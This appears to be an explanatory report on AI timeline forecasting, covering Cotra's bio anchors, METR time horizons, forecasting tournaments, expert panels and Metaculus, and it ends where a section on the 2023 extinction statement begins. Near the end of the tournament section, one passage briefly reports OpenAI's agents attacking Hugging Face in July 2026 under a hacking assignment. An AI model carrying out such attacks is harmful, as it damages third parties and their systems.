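
Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, raised her estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from about 15% to 35% and brought her median forward from 2050 to 2040.

Her main reason was that she had lowered her estimate of how capable a model would need to be. In 2020 she had imagined a model that could do almost any work a person can do remotely, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought a model that could automate most of the work of AI research might be enough. If people would need ten years to get from there to an AI scientist, and AI made them ten times as fast, they would need only one. A model that mainly writes and tests code also gets quick feedback, so she considered short horizons more plausible.

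She had also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed. Correcting this moves the date in the example above about two and a half years earlier. Some AI systems had improved faster than forecasters expected, and she now allowed for the money and automated research that profitable AI could bring to the field.

Cotra was surprised that companies hadn't done more to commercialise language models, and this made her more cautious. This was a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. She also worried about bias in both directions. She might be clinging to her published figures, or she might be swayed by her friends, most of whom expected AI soon, and by rarely hearing from anyone who thought her dates were too early.

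### How fast computation and algorithms improved

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by Scott Alexander on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the forecast with later measurements. It draws on a 2025 report card by John Crox, who used Epoch AI's data to check a successor to Cotra's model.

Cotra's assumptions about spending and chip prices were fairly accurate. Her big error was expecting the efficiency of algorithms to grow by about 30% a year, when it roughly tripled each year. The computation used in the largest training runs grew 3.6-fold a year, so computation and efficiency together grew 10.7-fold a year. Alexander gives the combined growth in the earlier models as 3.6-fold a year. Cotra's trends for the years after 2025 multiply to only about 2.5-fold, so his figure presumably reflects the faster growth she expected in the early 2020s.

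Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress came mainly from one paper, by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition program from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built. Researchers later found that algorithms improve much faster on hard problems than on nearly solved ones. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

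At least two critics had noticed the weakness. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist pointed out in passing how little evidence supported the figure. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn assumed faster progress and thought 2025 to 2040 was the most likely period. He also thought Cotra's model was overconfident because it gave trends such as algorithmic progress a single value instead of a range.

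Tom Davidson's successor to the model, published in 2023, allowed for AI speeding up AI research and had a median of 2043. When Crox put in Epoch AI's growth rates, it gave 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the method was sound and one input was wrong. That is reasonable, but the main evidence for 2030 is that many people now expect AGI around then. Sarma and colleagues report that models based on computation now mostly give dates in the 2030s. The measured rates are also uncertain. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the computation needed for a given language-model performance halves every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. Across that range, efficiency grows between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year.

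### Yudkowsky's objection to brain comparisons

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI since the early 2000s, rejected the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that brains and computer programs use computation so differently that the amount a brain needs doesn't constrain the amount a program needs. As a comparison, he pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI for the year when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. He also noted that in 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec had used a comparison with the brain to predict human-level machines by about 2010.

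Yudkowsky thought the computation required depends on how well people understand intelligence, and that a new idea could suddenly reduce the amount needed. Cotra accounted for better algorithms but assumed they would improve steadily. Yudkowsky expected a change more like the invention of the aeroplane, which people wouldn't have predicted from a smooth trend in engine power.

One reply is that Cotra's estimate is a rough upper limit. Epoch AI describes training one enormous model as an unusually brute-force route to transformative AI, so a cleverer method should only make it arrive sooner. This reply accepts much of Yudkowsky's point, since he argued that AGI would probably come before 2050.

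Another reply to Yudkowsky is that progress since 2020 has been much smoother than he expected. Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten that it has come mostly from more computation and measurable gains in efficiency, with no new approach replacing deep learning. The models that "think" for longer before answering, which appeared in 2024, are a partial exception, but Alexander considers them too small a change to count. He concludes that Yudkowsky was wrong about how progress would happen but probably right that Cotra's date was too late.

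Alexander reports that the model's dates barely change if he keeps only the brain-based anchor with a horizon of hours to days, because the very high and very low anchors cancel out. He admits that this could be good design or luck. Luck is a serious possibility, because Cotra chose which anchors to include, and without the evolution anchor the others would have centred on a lower value.

Evidence from today's models also gives Yudkowsky some support. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence (2026), Cotra puts the brain at roughly 10^15 FLOP a second and a leading model at perhaps 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token, a word or piece of a word. At a human reading speed of about five tokens a second, the model uses 2 × 10^12 FLOP a second, about a 500th of the figure for the brain. Such models can already solve mathematics problems that defeat nearly everyone, so some very difficult work doesn't require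 the brain's processing power, though models may still need to become far larger to be transformative.

### How METR measures a time horizon

Newer forecasts often start from what AI systems can do rather than how much computation they use. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR compared AI systems by the length of tasks they could complete.

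They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took a person a few seconds and the longest many hours. They timed skilled people with relevant experience who hadn't seen the project before, and averaged the times of those who succeeded. For tasks with no successful attempt, they estimated the length.

AI systems then attempted the same tasks, and METR fitted a curve to each system's successes and failures. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

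p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

h is the system's 50% time horizon, because the chance is one half when t equals h. b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 0.86, the system has an 80% chance on tasks of 2.4 hours and a 20% chance on tasks of 60 hours. An employer who needs reliable work should therefore pay more attention to the shorter figure. A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the system works for 12 hours, since it might finish the task in a few minutes.

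GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had one of about 12 hours. That is 7.7 doublings in 35 months, or one every four and a half months. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 but 89 days since 2024. Two months later it corrected its method, which lowered some recent horizons by up to 20%.

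### What different doubling times imply for 2030

The next table starts from 12 hours in February 2026 and assumes a constant doubling time. It counts a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000.

| Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2030 | When the horizon reaches one working month |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2 working months | November 2029 |
| 7 months | 2 working years | April 2028 |
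| 4 months | 165 working years | May 2027 |
| 3 months | 5,000 working years | January 2027 |

The forecasts for the end of 2030 range from a short project to more work than anyone could do in a lifetime. The forecast dates for reaching a one-month horizon are more useful because they are less than three years apart. They also matter more to people who expect AI to take over AI research. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures team, whose scenario *AI 2027* uses time horizons, thought AI would need a horizon of a few weeks to a few months to take over this research. That figure may not correspond exactly to METR's measure, because real research is messier than tasks a computer can mark.

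METR can't currently measure horizons that long. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), it estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a system succeeds half the time, METR needs many tasks close to that length, and it has few that take people so long. Timing people on a 40-hour task also takes a week of an expert's work for each attempt.

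Suppose METR had only eight tasks, each taking a person 30 hours. With b at 0.86 again, three successes would give a horizon of 17 hours, four would give 30 and five would give 54, so a single lucky run could almost double the estimate.

### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Cotra published new forecasts on Planned Obsolescence for the end of that year. Her forecasts for 2025 had been too high for most tests of AI ability and much too low for revenue. She had expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined revenue of $17 billion a year by December 2025, but it was about $30.5 billion.

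Her median forecast for the longest METR time horizon in 2026 was 24 hours. By early March she thought that was clearly too low, but METR has difficulty measuring long tasks, so it may be impossible to tell by how much. Her median forecast for the three companies' combined yearly revenue rate in December was $110 billion. News reports citing unnamed sources have already put OpenAI near $70 billion and Anthropic above $65 billion. She also forecast a top score of 169 on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, and GPT-6 Astra had reached 167 by September.

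She also chose ten tasks, and gave AI an 80% chance of managing each of the five easier ones by the end of the year and a 20% chance for each of the five harder ones. The table gives her verdicts on 13 August.

| Field | Easier task (80%) | Verdict | Harder task (20%) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at *Slay the Spire 2* | Not done |
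| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Clearly not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film from one paragraph | Not yet, but on track | Make a film of over ten minutes that could pass for a festival entry | Not done |
| Game design | Make a simple two-hour story game from one paragraph | Probably done | Make an excellent story game | Not done |
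| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a leading journal or conference | Ambiguous |

Some of these verdicts are generous. The verdict on the story game relied on games on sale that their makers advertise as almost entirely AI-made, but Cotra suspects that most took more human work than writing one paragraph. For the mathematics paper, AI had solved more than a dozen open problems with proofs that software could check, but several people doubted that it could explain the results well enough to write the paper. Cotra considered the forecast "beaten in spirit" because she had been thinking mainly of the mathematics. Two AI models helped her with the scoring.

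If the year had ended in August, with the party counted as not done, Cotra's average Brier score would have been 0.16 without the mathematics paper and 0.22 with it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave only probabilities of 80% and 20% would expect 0.16. Yet Cotra judges that milestones are arriving 30% to 50% faster than she predicted. The two assessments can both be right because the Brier score doesn't measure how long before its deadline a task was finished.

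In January she had also given a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 the leading AI company could dismiss all its technical staff and slow its progress by less than a quarter. She put the chance of an irreversible loss of human control over AI at 0.5%. In August she wrote that the faster milestones didn't necessarily justify raising her estimates for such extreme events, because she had picked tasks that were easy to specify, which tend to be easier for AI.

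## Forecasting contests and expert panels, 2021 to 2026

Most of the dates that AI researchers gave in surveys are too far in the future to check. Forecasting contests include questions that resolve within a few years, and organisers have now marked several groups' answers. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 expected far too little progress in AI's test scores. By the end of 2024, a more enthusiastic group was forecasting most test scores closely, but it expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies later earned.

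### Steinhardt's contest on MATH and MMLU

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks, or standard tests, by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One benchmark, MATH, consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and another, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to postgraduate level. The third tested whether software could recognise actions in short videos, and the fourth tested whether it could classify images altered to fool it. Each question had $5,000 in prizes.

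Steinhardt published the first results in *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022).

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | about 68% |
| Actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Altered images | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The forecasters gave probabilities for ranges of scores, and the MATH and MMLU results both fell at the extreme edge of those ranges. In 2021, when the best score on MATH was 6.9%, Steinhardt was surprised that they expected more than 50% by 2025. Google's Minerva model reached that level three years early, on the day of the 2022 deadline. If the deadline had been a day earlier, the best score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have looked slightly too high.

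Hypermind's software limited how wide a range people could enter, which explains some of the error but probably not much. Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, about $2,500 for a forecast without that limit. They gave only about a one in four chance that the best MATH score would be above 50.3% by 2026.

He thinks the typical machine-learning researcher's forecast would have been even further off. He had himself considered the Hypermind forecasts for MATH too bold, and his students thought he expected faster progress than most of the field. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. But nobody had recorded researchers' predictions beforehand, so his view of what they would have forecast is only an impression.

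In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following year. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6% and GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on MMLU, both well within his ranges. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) ranks him and the forecasting site Metaculus about equal first, followed by AI experts from a large 2022 tournament, then that tournament's superforecasters, and Hypermind last. He was judging his own work, on only two questions. The tournament's participants also hadn't made forecasts for 2023, so he had to compare their 2024 forecasts with newer ones from Metaculus. Still, experts who wrote down careful forecasts seem to have done much better than he had expected from hallway conversations in 2021.

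### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran that tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics or existential risk in general, and hoped that four months of argument would bring them closer together. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, outlines the process, which had four stages:

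1. Participants made forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts.
3. The organisers merged these into mixed teams, which wrote up their main arguments.
4. Each team read another team's arguments, and its members could revise their forecasts again.

The Institute could pay forecasters for accuracy on questions that would resolve soon, but forecasters could not wait until 2100 to be paid. For distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022) proposes for this purpose. Participants predict what other skilled forecasters will answer and earn more the closer they get. If the others are also weighing the evidence carefully, the best guess at their answer should be close to the truth. But reciprocal scoring can reward guessing the conventional opinion. Someone who believes a risk is 10% but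 expects the others to put it at 1% will earn more by predicting 1%. The Institute also offered prizes for written arguments that helped other people forecast better.

The table gives the median estimates for 2100. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of the world's population within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
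|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The expert figures in the last two rows come from the AI experts only. The superforecasters' 0.38% is slightly higher than the 0.225% they gave in a survey afterwards.

### Why the two groups didn't converge

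Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views. Hadshar reports that the spread of the superforecasters' dates for advanced AI shrank by 38% during the tournament, while the AI experts' spread grew by 35%, although only nine experts answered that question.

Some participants blamed the format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one says he often waited more than a week for a reply and had forgotten his own reasoning by then. Another doubts that written comments can settle anything so complicated. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

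Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters more worried about AI, gives a different explanation, quoted in Astral Codex Ten. He says the organisers spread the discussion over dozens of questions, while he wanted to focus on a few central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might pass human ability. He didn't notice anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning among the experts he met. Many superforecasters suspected that recent progress was more of the hype that had led to disappointment before, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

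The choice of experts may account for part of the gap. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. But both groups seemed competent when they had past data to work from, and they disagreed most about events that had never happened. Astral Codex Ten points out that they gave similar forecasts for global warming and for how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

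Opinions on when AGI would arrive were also less settled than the medians suggest. Superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI existed, but in the survey after the tournament they gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. That survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that had an equally profound effect. This may be a higher bar than Bostrom's, but it is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

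### Scoring 38 questions in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. They covered AI, climate technology, and nuclear and biological weapons. The Institute published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* and summarised them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

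The biggest surprise came from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems, enough for a gold medal. Superforecasters had given such a result by then a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6%, so their Brier scores are

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

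A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. The next table applies the same formula to three benchmarks, treating each as a yes-or-no question about whether AI would do as well as it did. QuALITY tests understanding of long passages of text.

| Outcome | Superforecasters' probability | Brier score | Experts' probability | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 0.82 | 21.4% | 0.62 |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 0.86 | 25.0% | 0.56 |
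| QuALITY | 20.1% | 0.64 | 43.5% | 0.32 |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 0.95 | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Average | 9.7% | 0.82 | 24.6% | 0.58 |

Both groups did badly, and the superforecasters did worse. The Brier score understates the difference on the Olympiad because it can't go above 1. The experts gave the result nearly four times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who had considered the two groups equally credible about AI and mathematics should afterwards have favoured the experts by nearly four to one.

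Across all the questions in their own fields, however, experts were no more accurate than superforecasters. The most likely reason is that experts tended to expect more change in the fields they studied, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. Superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

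Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. These rules suited many of the questions, which concerned slow-moving quantities or rare events that didn't happen. Suppose a rule gives a nuclear attack within a year a 0% chance and a careful forecaster gives it 3%. If there is no attack, the rule gets a perfect score of 0 and the forecaster gets 0.0009. The rule is penalized only if there is an attack, in which case it scores 1. Skill made some difference, since educated members of the public scored far worse than the participants. The median of the participants' forecasts was also much more accurate than a typical participant's forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, though not the trend rule.

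The Institute had hoped to learn whose views on extinction deserved more trust, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk. The people most and least worried about AI had given similar answers to many short-range questions, so their scores could hardly differ much. None of the 38 questions tested what they disagreed about, such as whether very capable machines would develop dangerous goals or whether people would stop them in time. The experts' better record on AI benchmarks is therefore a reason to take their predicted dates more seriously, but it is little help in judging their 3% estimate of the chance of extinction.

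### What would change their minds by 2030

In April and May 2023 the Institute tried again with fewer people, pairing 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in effective altruism had recommended the concerned experts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

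Both sides could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. But they mostly chose different "cruxes", the study's name for the questions most likely to change their minds by 2030. The concerned group's best cruxes were about alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The sceptics' were about whether lethal technologies would be developed and whether AI would be caught seeking power in harmful ways. The sceptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, but said real demonstrations would shift their views.

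The question about METR, described in the first section, was one of the few whose answer would change both groups' estimates of the danger. A finding of dangerous capabilities would make the sceptics more worried, and the lack of one by 2030 would reassure the concerned group. Economic effects and most advances in capability would have little effect on these estimates, so a sceptic could see AI win Olympiad gold without raising hers.

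Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate how much a good crux can do. Suppose a concerned participant starts at 25% and picks a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and the other would raise it to 29.7%:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

The average of a forecaster's possible estimates after learning the answer to a question, weighted by the chance of each answer, has to equal her starting estimate. If she expected the answer to raise her estimate, she should have raised it already. In one example, a sceptic starts at 1%, and an alarming answer with a 20% chance raises her estimate only to about 3.4%.

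The two sides disagreed much less about the distant future. Both gave roughly a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. For the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, at 30%, and the concerned group at 40%. But the sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group. One sceptic considered even a low probability serious, writing, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

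In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack was closer to the demonstrations the sceptics had asked for than anything available in 2023, though a sceptic could still reply that the agents had a hacking assignment and weren't seeking power.

### The AI Digest survey of 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, asked its followers to make forecasts for 2025. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025), 421 people replied between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and three quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction. Epoch AI later compared their median forecasts with the results.

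| Measure | At the time of the survey | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
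| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These people predicted benchmark scores far more accurately than the forecasters of 2021 and 2022, but they only had to look a year ahead. Some also had the advantage of answering after OpenAI announced its model o3 midway through the survey. The model raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to 71.7%.

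Epoch AI was puzzled that SWE-bench scores stopped near 80%, and doubted that faulty problems were the cause. OpenAI's audit in February 2026 makes faulty problems a more plausible explanation. It covered 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so the forecast of 88% may have been higher than a model could legitimately reach.

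Revenue forecasts were far too low for two reasons. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, when the true rate at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents also underestimated growth. They expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but it grew almost fivefold.

Respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its ratings of its models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomous action and 30% for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Their average Brier score was 0.26, about what they would have scored by answering 50% each time. A fourth question, on persuasion, never resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

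Those who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 made bolder benchmark forecasts than the rest, but their overall accuracy was about the same.

### The expert panel's dates for AGI

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of more than 300 computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in the AI industry, along with 60 superforecasters. To meet its definition of AGI, a commercial system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the person. The AGI question resolves when most of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

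In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI arriving before 2100. Assuming it does, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Without that assumption, the experts' date would be roughly 2057. An overall chance of 50% requires a conditional chance of 62.5% (0.5 / 0.8), and the experts put the conditional chance at 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

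Superforecasters, who expected slower progress than experts did in 2022, now expect some milestones sooner. They forecast that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than experts did. The experts' median forecast for the longest task AI would complete at that reliability by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. While the survey was still open, METR published a result of just over three hours for Claude Mythos Preview.

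Expert forecasts about mathematics from an earlier round already look too cautious. In 2025, only 23% of the experts expected AI to master FrontierMath by the end of 2030. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier, and that Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, considered that tier saturated.

### Catastrophe estimates in 2022 and 2026

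In May and June 2026, the panel answered the tournament's question about AI killing more than 10% of humanity within five years. Insider.gr, a Greek news site drawing on Bloomberg, gives the overall medians. The Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' estimates under slow and rapid progress.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
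| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Expert panel, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |

The experts' estimates for 2050 and 2100 are much lower than in 2022, but the panel is now far larger and includes many people who don't specialise in AI risk, so the drop doesn't show that experts have become less worried. The superforecasters' estimate for 2030 is ten times as high as before, even though less than five years remained, compared with eight in 2022. Their estimates for later in the century have barely changed.

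The panel also considered smaller disasters, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of one by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031, which implies about a 16% chance by 2031. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues questioned in 2025 gave a higher chance, 21.5%, of "dangerous capabilities" causing a catastrophe by late 2030, even though their threshold for deaths was a million. The questions differ in other ways, but the gap suggests that forecasts depend heavily on which experts are asked.

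Experts also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This didn't count because the question's wording covered only initial releases, and Anthropic had already released both models.

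### A vote share mistaken for a probability

In its first round, the panel read three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant. In the rapid one, it writes prize-worthy novels, outperforms any software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The Institute initially reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance.

The question actually asked what percentage of panelists would say in December 2030 that each scenario best matched reality. Suppose one expert is certain that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid", while another thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose it and a 77% chance that nobody will. Both could answer 23%, though the first sees no chance of a majority for "rapid". "Best matched" is also weaker than "came true", since a panelist has to pick the closest scenario even if none fits well.

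Readers pointed out both problems, and in November 2025 the Institute changed its wording to describe the figures as forecasts of the panel's answers. People still cite the old version as a 23% chance of something like AGI by 2030, although the panel was not asked to estimate that.

### How Metaculus dates have moved

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which combines its users' answers into a running forecast. The site has two long-standing questions about AGI. The easier one requires a system that can pass a text-based Turing test, do well on exams and play an old video game. The harder one adds a longer, more hostile Turing test and physical skills such as assembling a model car.

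| Metaculus question | Median date in October 2022 | Median date in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| "Weakly general" AI | 2028 | August 2028 |
| First general AI system | 2040 | October 2032 |

Hadshar gives the earlier dates, and the later ones come from the site's own list of questions. The forecast date for the harder milestone moved about eight years closer, while the date for the easier one hardly changed, despite nearly four years of rapid progress. Users may have judged the easier question well in 2022, or they may doubt that anyone will bother to run the required tests on a single system.

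These two snapshots leave out some reversals. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and shows that they mostly moved their forecasts for AGI earlier during 2023 and 2024, later during 2025, and earlier again in early 2026.

Metaculus users aren't a neutral sample either. In the summer of 2022 they put the chance of a global catastrophe this century at 30%, more than three times the superforecasters' figure on nearly the same question. Astral Codex Ten suggests the site is especially popular with people who worry about existential risk.

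### The State of AI Report grades itself

The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months. The next edition marks each one as a hit, a partial hit or a miss. State of AI Report (2026) reports 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among the 69 graded predictions made from 2018 to 2025. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

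The predictions come without probabilities, so readers can't tell from the record whether the writers were well calibrated. A rate of 48% would be excellent for unlikely events but poor for safe predictions. The writers say they mostly choose unlikely events, but they also grade their own predictions, and they advise readers to treat the partial hits with suspicion. That advice matters most for the 2025 predictions, which produced only two hits and five partial hits.

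An analysis of the predictions made up to 2024, which gave half credit for partly correct ones, found that the writers did best on what companies would build and sell (75%) and worst on investment and geopolitics (38% each). Many of the misses got the direction right but were too early. In 2018, for example, they predicted that access to Asian chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. They marked this as a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls.

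### Tournament questions that resolve in 2030

The next large set of answers from the 2022 tournament is due in 2030. The questions include:

- whether Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists (superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%);
- whether anyone has publicly demonstrated "advanced AI", a single system that can pass a two-hour Turing test, answer questions in many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game quickly;
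- scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY;
- American spending on computer research, and the share of the country's GDP that comes from software and information services;
- the share of people in OECD countries who have a job or are looking for one;
- global temperature, the share of electricity from sun and wind, the cost of green hydrogen and the amount of carbon dioxide captured from the air;
- how many international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths have occurred (both groups expected about two);
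- whether a nuclear weapon has caused large numbers of casualties;
- whether any of the tournament's catastrophes, including one caused by AI, has happened.

The superforecasters could turn out to be most wrong about when advanced AI will arrive. Their median date was 2060, and they were 90% confident that it would arrive between 2035 and 2120. The AI experts' range started in 2029.

Making Bostrom the judge avoids a long argument over definitions, but it makes the answer depend on one philosopher's opinion. If he affirms that AGI exists, the superforecasters will score 0.98 and the AI experts 0.83. If he doesn't, they will score 0.0001 and 0.008, so their scores will hardly differ.

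## The 2023 extinction statement and the argument over framing

In the spring of 2023, scientists and company heads signed public warnings about AI that, unlike the forecasts collected in tournaments, gave no probabilities. Critics replied that the warnings were hysterical, self-serving or a distraction from harm AI was already doing. In experiments since then, researchers have found little sign that stories about extinction make people worry less about present harms, but the effect on governments is much harder to measure.

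### Four texts from the spring of 2023

In March 2023, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. It had 27,565 signatures by 5 May. Signatories included Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but also Daron Acemoglu, an economist who expects AI to add very little to productivity.

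The extinction statement followed on 30 May. Its signatories wrote only that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compared the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories at its launch. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) from the Center for AI Safety, the American non-profit that organised the statement.

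Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist, answered the warnings in June with "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay on the website of his firm, a16z. The DAIR Institute (2023), a research group founded by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, had published a very different reply to the pause letter on 31 March. Gebru wrote it with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, her co-authors on a well-known paper about the dangers of language models. The pause letter cites that paper in its first footnote.

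| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Andreessen's essay | DAIR reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
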